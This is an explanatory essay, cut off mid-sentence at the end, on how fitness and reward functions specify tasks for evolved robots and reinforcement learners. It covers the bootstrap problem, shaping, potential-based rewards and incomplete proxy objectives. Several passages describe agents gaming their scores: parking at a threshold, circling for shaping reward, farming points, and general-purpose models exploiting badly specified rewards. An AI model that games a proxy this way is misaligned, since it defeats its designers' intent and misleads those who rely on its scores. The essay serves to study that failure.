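# Specifying fitness and reward in complex environments

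## What a fitness function is and how learning uses it

A fitness function is a rule that scores each candidate solution to a problem. Evolutionary algorithms search for good solutions by copying and varying the better ones over many rounds, using the score to choose which candidates to keep. A reward function does a similar job in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It scores what happens at each step, and the program tries to raise the long-run total. Control engineers usually reverse the sign and write a cost function, whose total the machine has to keep low.

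Designers use scores because they often know what they want a machine to achieve but not how it should do so. An industrial robot arm follows a procedure that engineers can write down in advance. Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008) point out in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* that a mobile robot in a changing environment usually has no such procedure, so the designer scores results and leaves the method to a search. They survey experiments in which real robots acquired their behaviour by artificial evolution, and describe the fitness function as often the limiting factor in how good the robots become.

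One task from that survey will be the running example. A robot must find objects, pick them up and carry them to a place called the nest, and its fitness is the number of objects at the nest when the trial ends. In the first version, the arena is a walled tabletop, empty except for a dozen wooden pegs and a five-centimetre-wide wheeled robot with a gripper and a few infrared sensors.

### The evolutionary loop

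The algorithm usually evolves the robot's controller, the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. In about 40% of the work that Nelson and colleagues describe, the controller is a neural network, which suits evolution because a list of adjustable numbers can represent it. The algorithm starts with a population of such lists, usually random.

Each candidate then needs a score. *Evolutionary Robotics* (2015), a review of the field's first two decades, divides the scoring into four steps:

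1. The candidate's code, its genotype, becomes a working controller or robot part.
2. The experimenter puts the robot in its environment.
3. The robot acts there for a while under observation.
4. A program computes a fitness value from the observations.

For the foraging robot, several minutes of driving, bumping and gripping come out of the fourth step as a single whole number.

Suppose a population of four controllers scores 0, 0, 1 and 3. A simple algorithm discards the two that scored 0 and copies the other two. It alters the copies by mutation (small random changes to the numbers) and crossover (splicing together two parents' lists of numbers), then tests the new population in the arena. This repeats for many generations until a good enough controller appears or the computing budget runs out.

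One of the discarded controllers may have carried a peg to within a centimetre of the nest while the other spun on the spot. The algorithm treats them alike because selection uses only the four numbers. Many selection schemes use even less information, just the order of the candidates. Nelson and colleagues report that this dependence commonly causes fitness to level off late in a run, because the function no longer distinguishes between the controllers in the population, even if an observer still could.

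Biologists also use the term fitness, but nobody writes the fitness function for a living organism. An organism's fitness is roughly its contribution of offspring to later generations, and biologists measure it by observing reproduction. In the arena, the score determines what gets copied, whereas in nature the score only summarises the copying that has happened. Nature has no designer whose wishes the score could misstate. The traits that raise fitness also vary with circumstances. Making a toxin may help a bacterium in one population but waste energy in another, where its rivals are immune. Some artificial systems imitate nature by using survival instead of a written score.

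### The reinforcement-learning loop

Reinforcement learning usually improves a single learner and scores it while it acts. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the standard picture, in which the learner is an agent that interacts with an environment. The agent receives an observation and chooses an action using its policy, the rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. The environment changes in response and produces a new observation and a reward. A learning algorithm uses the record of observations, actions and rewards to adjust the policy. For the foraging robot, the observation might be a set of infrared readings and the action a pair of wheel speeds. The reward might be 1 whenever a peg drops into the nest and 0 otherwise.

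The agent does not try to maximise each reward separately. It tries to maximise the return, a weighted sum of the rewards from now on:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 contributes 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, if it arrives after 15 steps, and about 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The agent therefore gains a little by being quick. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. At γ = 0 the agent pursues only the immediate reward.

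The discount factor γ can matter as much as the reward itself. By Murphy's rule of thumb, an agent with γ = 0.95 that acts ten times a second looks about two seconds ahead. If the foraging robot needs thirty seconds (300 steps) to fetch a peg, the peg is worth 0.95³⁰⁰, about 0.0000002, at the start of the trip, and the robot has almost no incentive to set out. With γ = 0.999, the same peg is worth 0.74. A designer who chooses γ therefore also chooses how much a distant peg matters.

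How does the reward change the policy? Many methods keep an estimate V(s) of the return that the agent can expect from a situation s. After each step they correct it:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

In this rule, s′ is the next situation, r is the reward just received, and η (eta) sets the size of the correction. Suppose the robot is holding a peg some way from the nest, where its estimate is 0.2. It moves closer, receives no reward, and arrives in a situation with an estimate of 0.6. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, the old estimate rises from 0.2 to about 0.24. Over many trips, the value of a delivery spreads backwards from the nest to the places from which the robot can reach it. Q-learning, a closely related rule, keeps an estimate for every action in every situation, so the agent can take the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy's parameters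 directly, in the direction that raises the expected return.

In all these methods the designer specifies what they want through the reward r, and in an evolutionary algorithm they do so through the fitness value. Reinforcement learning receives a reward at every step, while evolution typically receives one fitness value per trial, but neither has access to what the designer meant by these numbers.

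Replacing a final score with rewards for individual events can change the task. A reward of 1 per delivery adds up to the final count of pegs in the nest only if delivered pegs stay there. A robot that takes a peg out and brings it back collects a second reward, although the final count is the same.

### The intended objective and the proxy

The intended objective is what the designer wants, whether or not it is written down. The proxy is the score used in its place during training. An agent can do extremely well on the proxy and still fail to give the user what they wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking when it looks deliberate.

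In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected total of one numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to be true of it, rather than confirming or refuting the hypothesis. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes from these conditions that a reward function cannot encode goals that involve incomparable outcomes, or values with no common measure. For example, someone might refuse to say that a tidy room outweighs a broken heirloom, that the heirloom outweighs the room, or that the two are equal, but a single score has to imply one of the three.

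This limit is real, but most practical problems arise because the designer left out part of a goal that could have been expressed as a number.

### The parts of a task specification

Four things together define a task: the scoring rule, the rules and physics of the environment, what the learner and the grader can observe, and when a trial ends. The grader is the program, model or person that turns the robot's work into a score. Nelson and colleagues observe that designers build knowledge of the solution into the fitness function, but also into the choice of sensors and actuators, the training environment and the initial conditions. Changing any of these other choices may change the task even if the scoring rule stays the same.

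The physics matters because an optimiser will use whatever the environment permits. Many experimenters evolve controllers in simulation, which is faster and spares the hardware, and then find that the result does not work on the real robot, a problem known as the reality gap. According to *Evolutionary Robotics*, evolutionary algorithms are likely to exploit every inaccuracy of a simulator. A real arena removes the simulator's errors, but the same review warns that uncontrolled conditions, such as the light in the room, may influence fitness there too. A fitness function meant only to count pegs may then also reward behaviour that depends on the room's lighting.

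An agent rarely observes the full state of the world. In Murphy's example, a picture of a door could come from many places in a building, each calling for a different action, so an agent that acts on the current picture alone will sometimes choose wrongly, however carefully the designer wrote the reward. The grader's observations can also be incomplete. If a camera above the nest only counts pegs at the end of the trial, nothing that happened on the way can affect the score.

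Whether and when a task ends also affects which behaviour scores well. Reinforcement-learning researchers distinguish episodic tasks, which end and then restart, from continual tasks, which may go on forever. If the foraging trial lasts ten minutes, a robot that finishes with a flat battery and all twelve pegs in the nest gets a perfect score. In a continual task, the same flat battery could leave the robot useless from then on. If the trial has no time limit but ends once all the pegs are in the nest, and γ = 1, a robot that takes an hour scores as well as one that takes a minute.

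### From the arena to a house

A wide task has many different situations, many outcomes that matter and many routes to a high score. A task can have one of these features without the others. Chess has an enormous number of positions, but only the result of the game counts, and players can reach it only through legal moves. Collecting pegs in an empty arena is narrow in all three ways, but it was still hard by the standards of early evolutionary robotics. Nelson and colleagues place carrying objects to a goal among the more complex tasks studied, and the most complex behaviours evolved by 2008 combined three or four simpler ones.

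Now put a larger version of the robot in a furnished house and keep the score as it was. People live there, and there are stairs, doors, glasses and a cat. The situations multiply at once, since the furniture moves and no two mornings look alike. The problem resembles a video game that generates a new level for every attempt, where, as Murphy explains, an agent has to generalise across related environments and cannot rely on having learned one of them. The number of outcomes that somebody cares about grows as well, and "objects at the nest" leaves a good deal open:

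- Which things count as objects. The owner probably means toys and laundry, and probably does not mean the house keys, a full cup of coffee or somebody's medicine.
- What state they should arrive in. A broken plate still reaches the nest, and a grader that counts pieces would score it higher than a whole one.
- Whether anyone was using them.
- What may happen to everything else, such as a vase on the route, a scratched floor or a front door that the robot leaves open.
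- How the robot should behave around people: whether it may block the stairs, wake a baby, or get a child to do the carrying.
- Whether the nest has to stay where it is. Moving the basket to the toys also puts toys at the nest.
- When to stop, and whether an instruction to stop outranks the next object.

None of these questions mattered in the arena, because the pegs were all alike, there was nothing to break and nobody to disturb, and the nest was a mark on the table. The count was a good proxy there largely because the arena lacked these complications.

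In the house example, leaving something out of the score amounts to giving it a weight of zero. One policy might bring in ten objects and break the vase, while another brings in nine and leaves it intact. The owner may well prefer the second policy, but the score ranks the first higher, so either learning loop will favour it.

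## Why rewarding success alone fails on hard tasks, and what added guidance costs

The number of pegs at the nest is an aggregate fitness value because it measures how much of the task the robot completed, not how the robot did it. A designer who uses it makes no guess about how the robot should search, grip or steer, so evolution can arrive at a method nobody had thought of. But in the first generation the controllers are random and probably all score zero, so selection cannot favour any of them and the search drifts. Researchers call this the bootstrap problem.

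The designer can get the search started by also rewarding intermediate steps, such as closing the gripper on something or getting nearer to the nest. But each extra reward relies on the designer's guess about how the task will be solved, and a controller may earn it without delivering a peg.

### How quickly accidental success becomes unlikely

To score a single point, the robot must reach a peg, grip it, carry it to the nest and release it there. Suppose that a random controller that has got through one of these steps has a one-in-ten chance of getting through the next before the trial ends, and the same chance at the first step. The chance of a delivery is then 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. With a chance p for each of k steps, a random controller succeeds with probability pᵏ, and at least one of N such controllers succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − pᵏ)ᴺ. For a population of 100 the figures are:

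| Steps needed | Chance for one controller | Chance that any of 100 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 63% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% |

Much of the research that Nelson and colleagues surveyed used populations of 20 to 100, and most tasks took 20 to 300 generations. With 100 controllers per generation, the four-step task would need about 100 generations of blind search before the first delivery, and a six-step task about 10,000. In a house, a closed door and a lid on the laundry basket could easily add two steps.

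The one-in-ten figure is invented, and real steps are not equally hard. A controller that drives in long straight lines will meet more pegs than one that spins on the spot. But the chances still multiply, so each further difficult step cuts the chance of success by a large factor.

Even a delivery is weak evidence of skill, because the same controller may fail when the pegs are in different positions. Researchers therefore averaged each controller's fitness over several trials in some of the experiments that used aggregate scores.

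Reinforcement learning has the same problem. If all the value estimates start at zero and the robot receives no reward, the correction η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)] is zero at every step, so the estimates stay at zero even if the robot wanders for a million steps.

### Seven classes of fitness function

Nelson and colleagues sort fitness functions by how much the designer has to know about the solution beforehand:

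| Class | What the designer supplies | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Examples of the right output for each input | Very high |
| Behavioural | Rewards for particular movements or reactions | High |
| Functional incremental | A series of scores, starting with a simple ability | Moderate to high |
| Tailored | Rewards for full or partial completion, often mixed with behavioural ones | Moderate |
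| Environmental incremental | One score in surroundings that get harder, as when the robot at first starts with a peg already in its gripper | Moderate |
| Competitive | A contest in which other evolving robots affect the score | Very low to moderate |
| Aggregate | Success or failure, or the final amount achieved | Very low |

A behavioural function from a 1996 experiment shows how specific such knowledge can be. Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada wanted a small wheeled robot to drive around a looped maze without hitting the walls. At each moment it scored

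f = v̄ (1 − √|vₗ − vᵣ|)(1 − s)

where vₗ and vᵣ are the speeds of the left and right wheels, v̄ is their mean, and s is the strongest reading from the infrared proximity sensors. Take all of these on a scale from 0 to 1. A robot with both wheels at 0.8 and a sensor reading of 0.1 scores 0.72. If one wheel slows to 0.4 so that the robot turns, the score falls to about 0.20. The function therefore rewards driving fast, driving straight and keeping away from things.

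The fitness function worked well in the maze, where the best controller after 50 generations could keep the robot circulating indefinitely. It would work poorly in the foraging arena, because pegs also set off the infrared sensors, so the function's last factor would penalise the robot for approaching them.

Tailored functions include at least one term for the result. For a two-legged walking robot, one team used

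F = c₁d − c₂b

where d is the distance that the robot covered, b is the average downward movement of its torso, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that the designers chose. The robot earns the distance term however it walks, while the other term expresses a preference for a smooth gait. The balance between them matters. If c₂ is too large, a robot that lurches forward can score below zero, and one that stands still does better.

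An aggregate function for walking drops everything except the result:

F = d

With this function, a population of 30 controllers for a six-legged robot on a treadmill produced working gaits after 23 generations. Another team had taken up to 50 generations to evolve gaits for a legged robot, using a far more elaborate score that multiplied terms for leg strides, overloaded motors, balance and scraping the belly on the floor. The comparison is loose because the robots differed, but the extra terms were clearly not needed to evolve a gait.

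Distance works as an aggregate score partly because almost any twitch of the legs moves the robot a little, so the first generation already contains better and worse walkers. Counting pegs in the nest gives no such small differences among the weakest robots, because a peg is either in the nest or not.

One box-pushing experiment compared four fitness functions on the same task. All four produced reasonably competent controllers, and the experimenters judged that the simplest function, which contained the least prior information, produced the best ones. Nelson and colleagues caution that the differences were not truly statistically significant, but the designers' ideas about what a good solution should look like may not have helped.

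One survey, by Nelson and colleagues, singles out four systems as the most complex, each with three or four coordinated sub-behaviours. Three of the four used scores that contained relatively little prior knowledge, while many experiments on simple homing or obstacle avoidance used complicated scores. However, Nelson and colleagues note that most failed attempts were probably never published. A survey of published successes will therefore understate how often a simple score failed to guide the search.

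Designers can also switch during the search from added guidance to rewarding only success. In one complex experiment, teams of robots competed to find each other's goal in a maze. Until a controller in the population won a game, the algorithm rewarded distance travelled and penalised getting stuck. After that, it scored only wins, draws and losses.

### A very simple task on which guidance failed

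Schmickl, Zahadat and Hamann (2016), in *Sooner than Expected*, looked for the simplest task on which ordinary evolution fails. Their candidate, "Wankelmut" (German for fickleness), takes place on a single row of cells that rises in height from one end to the other. An agent has to climb past an upper threshold, then descend past a lower one, and repeat this until the trial ends.

The agent can sense the height of the cells on either side, and it needs only one bit of memory to record whether it should be climbing or descending. A few lines of code solve the task. The experimenters also set the connections of a small neural network by hand and got a nearly optimal solution, so the networks they evolved could in principle solve it.

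In each experiment they ran evolution 30 times with a population of 150 for 300 generations, using two kinds of neural network. They first gave controllers a point for every correct change of direction. The best controllers scored highly by following a fixed route back and forth, but failed when the experimenters flipped the slope. Testing every controller on both slopes and keeping the lower score made this harder, but the intended behaviour still did not evolve.

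The next score added guidance at every step. An agent that should be climbing received the height of its cell as a reward, and one that should be descending received the negative of that height. The controllers that evolved went almost to the threshold and stopped there for the rest of the trial. Crossing it would have switched their task to descending, and their height would then have lowered their score. By stopping, they scored significantly higher than the hand-written program that performed the task perfectly.

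Schmickl and colleagues then combined a large reward for each change of direction with a small reward for position, given either at every step or only at the end of the trial, so parking was no longer a good strategy. One kind of network evolved the first turn but not the turn back, while the other oscillated rapidly without responding properly to the slope.

According to the paper, this small problem is hard because the switch is useless until the agent can both climb and descend, and the two movements are useless without the switch. The paper also suggests that evolving the descent may destroy the connections that produced the climb. Evolution reached optimal behaviour when it started from the hand-made network instead of random ones, so the search worked once it began near a solution.

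They also claim more broadly that any evolutionary method will fail here unless it favours separate modules or protects abilities that have already evolved. That goes well beyond their experiment, which tested one simple algorithm, two types of network and four scoring rules, and they acknowledge that plain evolution may fail even on simpler tasks. The result does show that several sensible-looking scores can fail even in a one-dimensional world.

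### Splitting the task

Another way to provide guidance is to divide the task and evolve a controller for each part. Duarte, Oliveira and Christensen (2015) tried this on a rescue task in *Evolution of Hybrid Robotic Controllers for Complex Tasks*. A small wheeled robot had to leave a room with obstacles, take the correct two turns in a maze, find a teammate and lead it back. Flashing lights near the start of the maze indicated the turns, so the robot had to remember them.

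A single neural network failed to learn the whole task reliably, even though its score included bonuses for leaving the room, finding the teammate and returning, and credit for getting closer to each goal. After 1,000 generations, controllers left the room in 92% of tests and reached the correct exit of the maze in 51%, but completed the rescue in 17% on average.

The team then divided the rescue into leaving the room, solving the maze and returning. They split solving the maze into following a wall, turning left and turning right. After evolving these parts, they evolved another network to choose which part should control the robot at each moment. The best complete controller succeeded in 94% of simulated tests and in 22 of 24 trials on a real robot. Seven of the ten evolutionary runs produced controllers that succeeded more than 89% of the time, and the other three failed, which is a fairer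 comparison with the earlier average.

The improvement required much human knowledge. The score for the top-level network mainly rewarded it for choosing a part that the designers considered valid at that point, such as the maze-solving part when the robot was in the maze. Duarte and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a task restricts the possible solutions and may exclude the best one. For example, a designer who split tidying a house into finding an object and carrying it to the basket would rule out the quicker method of first sweeping several toys into a pile.

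### What has changed since

Later systems have learned much harder tasks from rewards for success, with far more practice and often a much better starting point. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its reward depended only on who won. Every game had a winner, so even random play produced a signal to learn from.

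Over 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner openings that people had developed over many centuries, then abandoned some of them for new ones that human professionals now study. Advocates of aggregate fitness had hoped for this kind of novelty. But a foraging robot alone in an arena has no opponent to beat and can fail in every trial.

Developers of large language models get past the bootstrap problem by first training a model to reproduce enormous amounts of text, and only then using reinforcement learning to improve skills such as mathematics and coding. In the classification above, they start with the class that contains the most prior knowledge and finish with something close to the class that contains the least. If the model already solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, a hundred attempts will yield about ten successes to learn from. But if it solves the problem only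 once in 10,000 attempts, a hundred will usually yield none, so the bootstrap problem returns.

The designer's knowledge thus goes into the starting point instead of the score, much as it did when Schmickl and colleagues began from a hand-made network. This makes the rarity of success less of an obstacle, but it does not correct a score that rewards the wrong thing. Dharna and colleagues argue from the cases they collected that today's general-purpose models still exploit badly specified rewards, and that the models' greater abilities can make the problem worse.

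### Guidance that cannot change the best policy

Reinforcement-learning researchers call extra reward that guides a learner through intermediate steps "shaping". Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm (1998) described one of the classic failures of shaping in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They wanted a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal, so they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle went round in circles near its starting point, earning reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the other half.

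A loop of four cells is enough to reproduce the problem. Suppose the foraging robot carries a peg around a square of cells A, B, C and D, with the nest next to C. The nest is 3 moves from A, 2 from B, 1 from C and 2 from D. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each move that brings it closer to the nest, nothing for a move away, and a further 1 for delivering the peg, which ends the trial.

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a robot that starts at A and delivers the peg immediately has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.52. A robot that circles forever receives 1 + 0.9 on its first lap, and each later lap is worth 0.9⁴ times the one before. Its return is 1.9 / (1 − 0.9⁴), or about 5.52, so the best policy is never to deliver the peg.

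A larger reward for delivery would fix this particular case. Duarte and colleagues adjusted their fitness functions in a similar way. When evolution exploited a term meant only for early guidance, they lowered its weight or raised the weights of the others. But the right size for the delivery reward depends on details that are easy to miss, such as the value of γ. In the loop, the reward must exceed about 3.5 when γ is 0.9, and about 48.5 when γ is 0.99.

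Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999) found a more general remedy in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward to each move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a situation with a higher potential usually earns a bonus, and moving back costs one. Over a whole trip through the situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

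[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and every later potential cancels in the same way. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, provided the trip either goes on forever with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, or ends in a situation whose potential is zero. The return of every policy that starts from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, so the policy that was best before is still best.

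For the loop, let the potential be minus the distance to the nest, so that A has −3 and the nest has 0. The rewards for guidance alone, again with γ = 0.9, become:

| Move | Distance to nest | Reward for approach only | Reward from the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 to 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| B to C | 2 to 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| C to D | 1 to 2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| D to A | 2 to 3 | 0 | −0.7 |
| C to nest | 1 to 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

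Circling forever now has a return of 3. Going straight to the nest has a return of 3.81, with 3 from the potential and 0.81 from the discounted delivery. Delivering is better by 0.81, the same as without guidance, but the robot now gets useful feedback from its first move.

Ng and colleagues also proved that if an extra reward for moves is not potential-based, adding it changes the best policy for some combination of environment and original reward. A designer who knows the environment well may still be able to use another kind of bonus without changing the best policy, but only the potential-based form is safe in every environment.

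### What the theorem leaves to the designer

The theorem guarantees that adding a potential doesn't change which policy is best under the original reward, so the original reward has to be right. If the score for tidying the house doesn't include a penalty for breaking a vase, a potential will help the robot learn to tidy, but the best policy still won't take the vase into account.

The NetHack Challenge, a 2021 competition for programs that play the dungeon game NetHack, shows how hard it can be to find a workable original reward. To win the game, a player must descend through dozens of levels, recover an amulet and escape with it. No entry came close, so ranking by wins alone would have tied them all at zero. The organisers used the median in-game score to separate the entries.

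That score includes 50 points for each new level of the dungeon and four for each point of experience, which players gain mostly by killing monsters. Some agents stayed on the early levels to collect points instead of going deeper. Careful human players also spend time there, because a weak character soon dies further down, so the score was somewhat useful as a guide. But it kept rewarding preparation even when no progress followed. Adding a potential to this score might help an agent learn faster, but the best policy would still be the one that collected the most points.

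The theorem also doesn't show how to choose Φ. A constant potential satisfies it but provides no guidance, and a bad potential can slow learning. Suppose the nest is just behind a wall and the only door is at the far end of the room. If the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the nest, the robot loses reward as it heads for the door and gets it back only on the other side. Going through the door is still the best policy, but the robot may spend most of its training against the wall. Researchers call a score deceptive when it leads away from the real solution.

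Ng and colleagues point out that an ideal potential would be the best return obtainable from each situation. An agent could then choose well by looking one step ahead. But the designer would already need to know how to solve the task in order to calculate that potential.

The cancellation that makes this kind of shaping safe also limits its use in evolution, where selection usually depends only on the total for a trial. If every trial starts in the same situation and ends with a potential of zero, the bonuses add the same constant to every controller's total. They therefore don't change the ranking, so they don't help a population that is stuck at zero pegs.

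With γ = 1, the bonuses add up to the final potential minus the initial potential, so the total carries some information if the final potential is not zero. Schmickl and colleagues in effect used such a total when they rewarded the agent's final position, with a weight too small to outweigh a single correct change of direction. This reward removed the incentive to stay at the threshold, but the full behaviour still did not evolve.

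## What a written objective leaves out as the task widens

In the house, a count of objects leaves out the vase, the sleeping baby and the open front door, and adding a potential does not put them back. An omission need not do any harm, since a robot might fetch toys all day without going near the vase. The argument that omissions do more harm as tasks widen has four premises:

1. A wider task affects more things that people care about.
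2. The designer lists only some of those things in the score.
3. Listed and unlisted things compete for the same scarce resources, such as time, space or money.
4. A strong optimiser moves resources to wherever they raise the score.

If all four hold, the optimiser keeps taking resources from the unlisted things until there is nothing left to take.

Few people dispute that designers leave things out of a written objective. They forget some things, cannot measure others, and often don't know how to weight the rest. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) repeats an earlier remark that it is hard to put a dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. The premises about competition and strong optimisation are easier to doubt, and a small example shows how much the argument depends on them.

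### Nine hours of battery

Suppose that the robot has nine hours of battery a week to divide among toys, laundry and care. Care here means the extra time that it takes to move slowly around people and fragile things. The owner's true value is the sum of the square roots of the hours:

true value = √toys + √laundry + √care

Square roots give diminishing returns. The first hour on a job adds 1, while the fourth adds only about 0.27. The designer's proxy leaves out care:

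proxy = √toys + √laundry

| Hours on toys, laundry and care | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7 | 2.00 | 4.65 |
| 2, 2, 5 | 2.83 | 5.06 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 4, 4, 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

The even split is best for the owner. An optimiser that starts there and maximises the proxy ends with 4.5 hours on each of two jobs and none on the third. The proxy rises from 3.46 to 4.24, while the true value falls from 5.20 to 4.24. Most of that loss comes near the end. Moving the last 36 seconds of care from the third job to the other two adds about 0.002 to the proxy and removes about 0.1 from the true value.

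The loss grows with the number of things that matter. With B hours and L equally important jobs, the best total is √(BL). If the proxy lists only J of the jobs, the optimiser reaches √(BJ), or √(J/L) of the best total. A proxy that lists two jobs therefore yields 82% of the best total when three jobs matter, 45% when ten matter, and 20% when fifty matter.

### A theorem about unlisted attributes

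In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this kind of argument into a general model. A state of the world, s, consists of L attributes that a person cares about, and a utility function U rises with each of them. The possible states are those where C(s) ≤ 0. The constraint function C also rises with every attribute, so the attributes cannot all increase forever. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot receives a proxy that depends on only J < L of the attributes, and it keeps increasing the proxy towards its highest possible value.

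They first prove that if this process settles on a final state, every unlisted attribute is at its floor there. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the room this frees under the constraint to raise a listed attribute. That would increase the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

A floor may be harmless, so this result alone does not show that the person ends up worse off. For that they prove a stronger theorem, which has two conditions:

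- For every level of utility u, the possible states worth at least u form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one unlisted attribute has a low enough floor, so that things can get very bad before it stops falling.

When both conditions hold, every incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below, however low u is and whatever method the robot uses. The compactness condition is also necessary for this guarantee.

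Diminishing returns are the main reason to expect compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the amount of the constraint that the increase uses up. Compactness follows if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, provided that U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute and that the amount of the constraint used per unit increase in any attribute always stays above some fixed positive value.

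The battery example illustrates only the weaker theorem, because care cannot fall below zero hours and the true value cannot fall below 4.24 once the proxy is at its maximum. An unlimited loss requires something that can keep getting worse, such as damage to the house.

Their example is a system that chooses what people see in an online feed. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four amounts, and the squares of those amounts may add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. Maximizing a proxy that contains only revenue and engagement quality gives about 7.1 to each and nothing to the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In a simulation that began with high diversity and well-being, total value rose at first, levelled off and then fell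 quickly. Using any other pair of attributes as the proxy also ended in a loss. The numbers are invented, so the simulation illustrates the theorem but provides no evidence about real feeds.

### When leaving something out does little harm

The argument fails if the robot cannot affect what the designer left out. If the owner reserves three hours for care, the robot can only divide the other six. Moving from five hours of toys and one of laundry to three of each then raises both the proxy and the true value by 0.23. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the unlisted attributes stay constant and the proxy weighs the listed ones correctly, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. A designer who has not listed the attributes must find another way to hold them constant, so researchers have tried to measure and penalise side effects in general.

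An omission can do harm when two options score equally, even if what was omitted does not compete with the written objective. For example, two routes to the nest may be equally short, with a vase beside one of them. Avoiding the vase would not lower the robot's score, but it would not raise it either, so the robot has no incentive to choose the safer route. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) formalizes this by splitting the true reward into the part used in training and a missing part. If the training reward rates two actions equally and the missing part favours the one the policy does not take, the policy is optimal in training but not for the true reward.

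What the objective omits may also improve along with what it lists. Toys and laundry on the floor cause accidents, so suppose that an hour spent on either does as much for safety as 12 minutes of care. The last term of the true value becomes √(care + 0.2 × (toys + laundry)). The split that maximises the proxy, 4.5, 4.5 and 0, now has a true value of 5.58, while the best possible is 5.61, so the designer could leave safety out of this score and lose almost nothing.

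A correlation in past data is much weaker support. Consider a robot that always splits its time evenly but has a different amount of battery each week. In weeks with more battery it spends more time on all three jobs, so care correlates perfectly with toys and laundry. An optimiser that can change the split breaks the correlation at once. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a definition from Laidlaw and colleagues that allows for this. Under that definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. With nine hours of battery, the even-splitting robot has a true value of 5.20 and the optimised one 4.24, so the proxy is hackable despite the perfect correlation.

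Stopping early can help too. A robot that starts with 1, 1 and 7 hours spends more time on care than the owner wants. Moving an hour from care to toys loses about 0.20 in value from care and gains about 0.41 from toys. The true value keeps rising until the hours are split evenly, and an owner who stops the robot there gets the best possible result even though the proxy is incomplete.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small improvements in a proxy also improve utility if the proxy lists the attributes with the highest sensitivities. They assume that the robot never sacrifices an unlisted attribute without gaining something listed in return. A person can sustain these gains by revising the list as the sensitivities change, as long as the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up and doesn't prevent the revisions.

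It is hard to know when to stop optimising a proxy or revise it, because the proxy keeps rising after the true reward has peaked. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which the true reward rose with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains two theorems that fit this pattern. The first is that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an enormous amount of information about the true reward. The second is that, however little information is available, there is some proxy with which a sufficiently constrained agent improves on the present situation. The designer still has to find that proxy and a safe level of constraint.

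*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) concludes that developers of general-purpose AI should limit optimisation on principle, because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. This argument is strongest where the harm is slow or hard to see. By contrast, the owner of the house would notice a broken vase the same evening and could stop the robot without having predicted the breakage.

### Paying for the work that can be measured

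Employers face the same problem when they can measure only part of a job. In his 1975 essay *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, the management scholar Steven Kerr wrote that universities, for example, hope for good teaching but reward professors mainly for research. Skalse and colleagues mention that some universities rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

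The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the problem a mathematical form in 1991. They proved that people with several tasks shift effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this result to AI systems. In their model an agent's work has N qualities, the evaluation covers K of them, and the agent divides a fixed amount of effort among all N. The agent acts as if it gave each quality the following weight:

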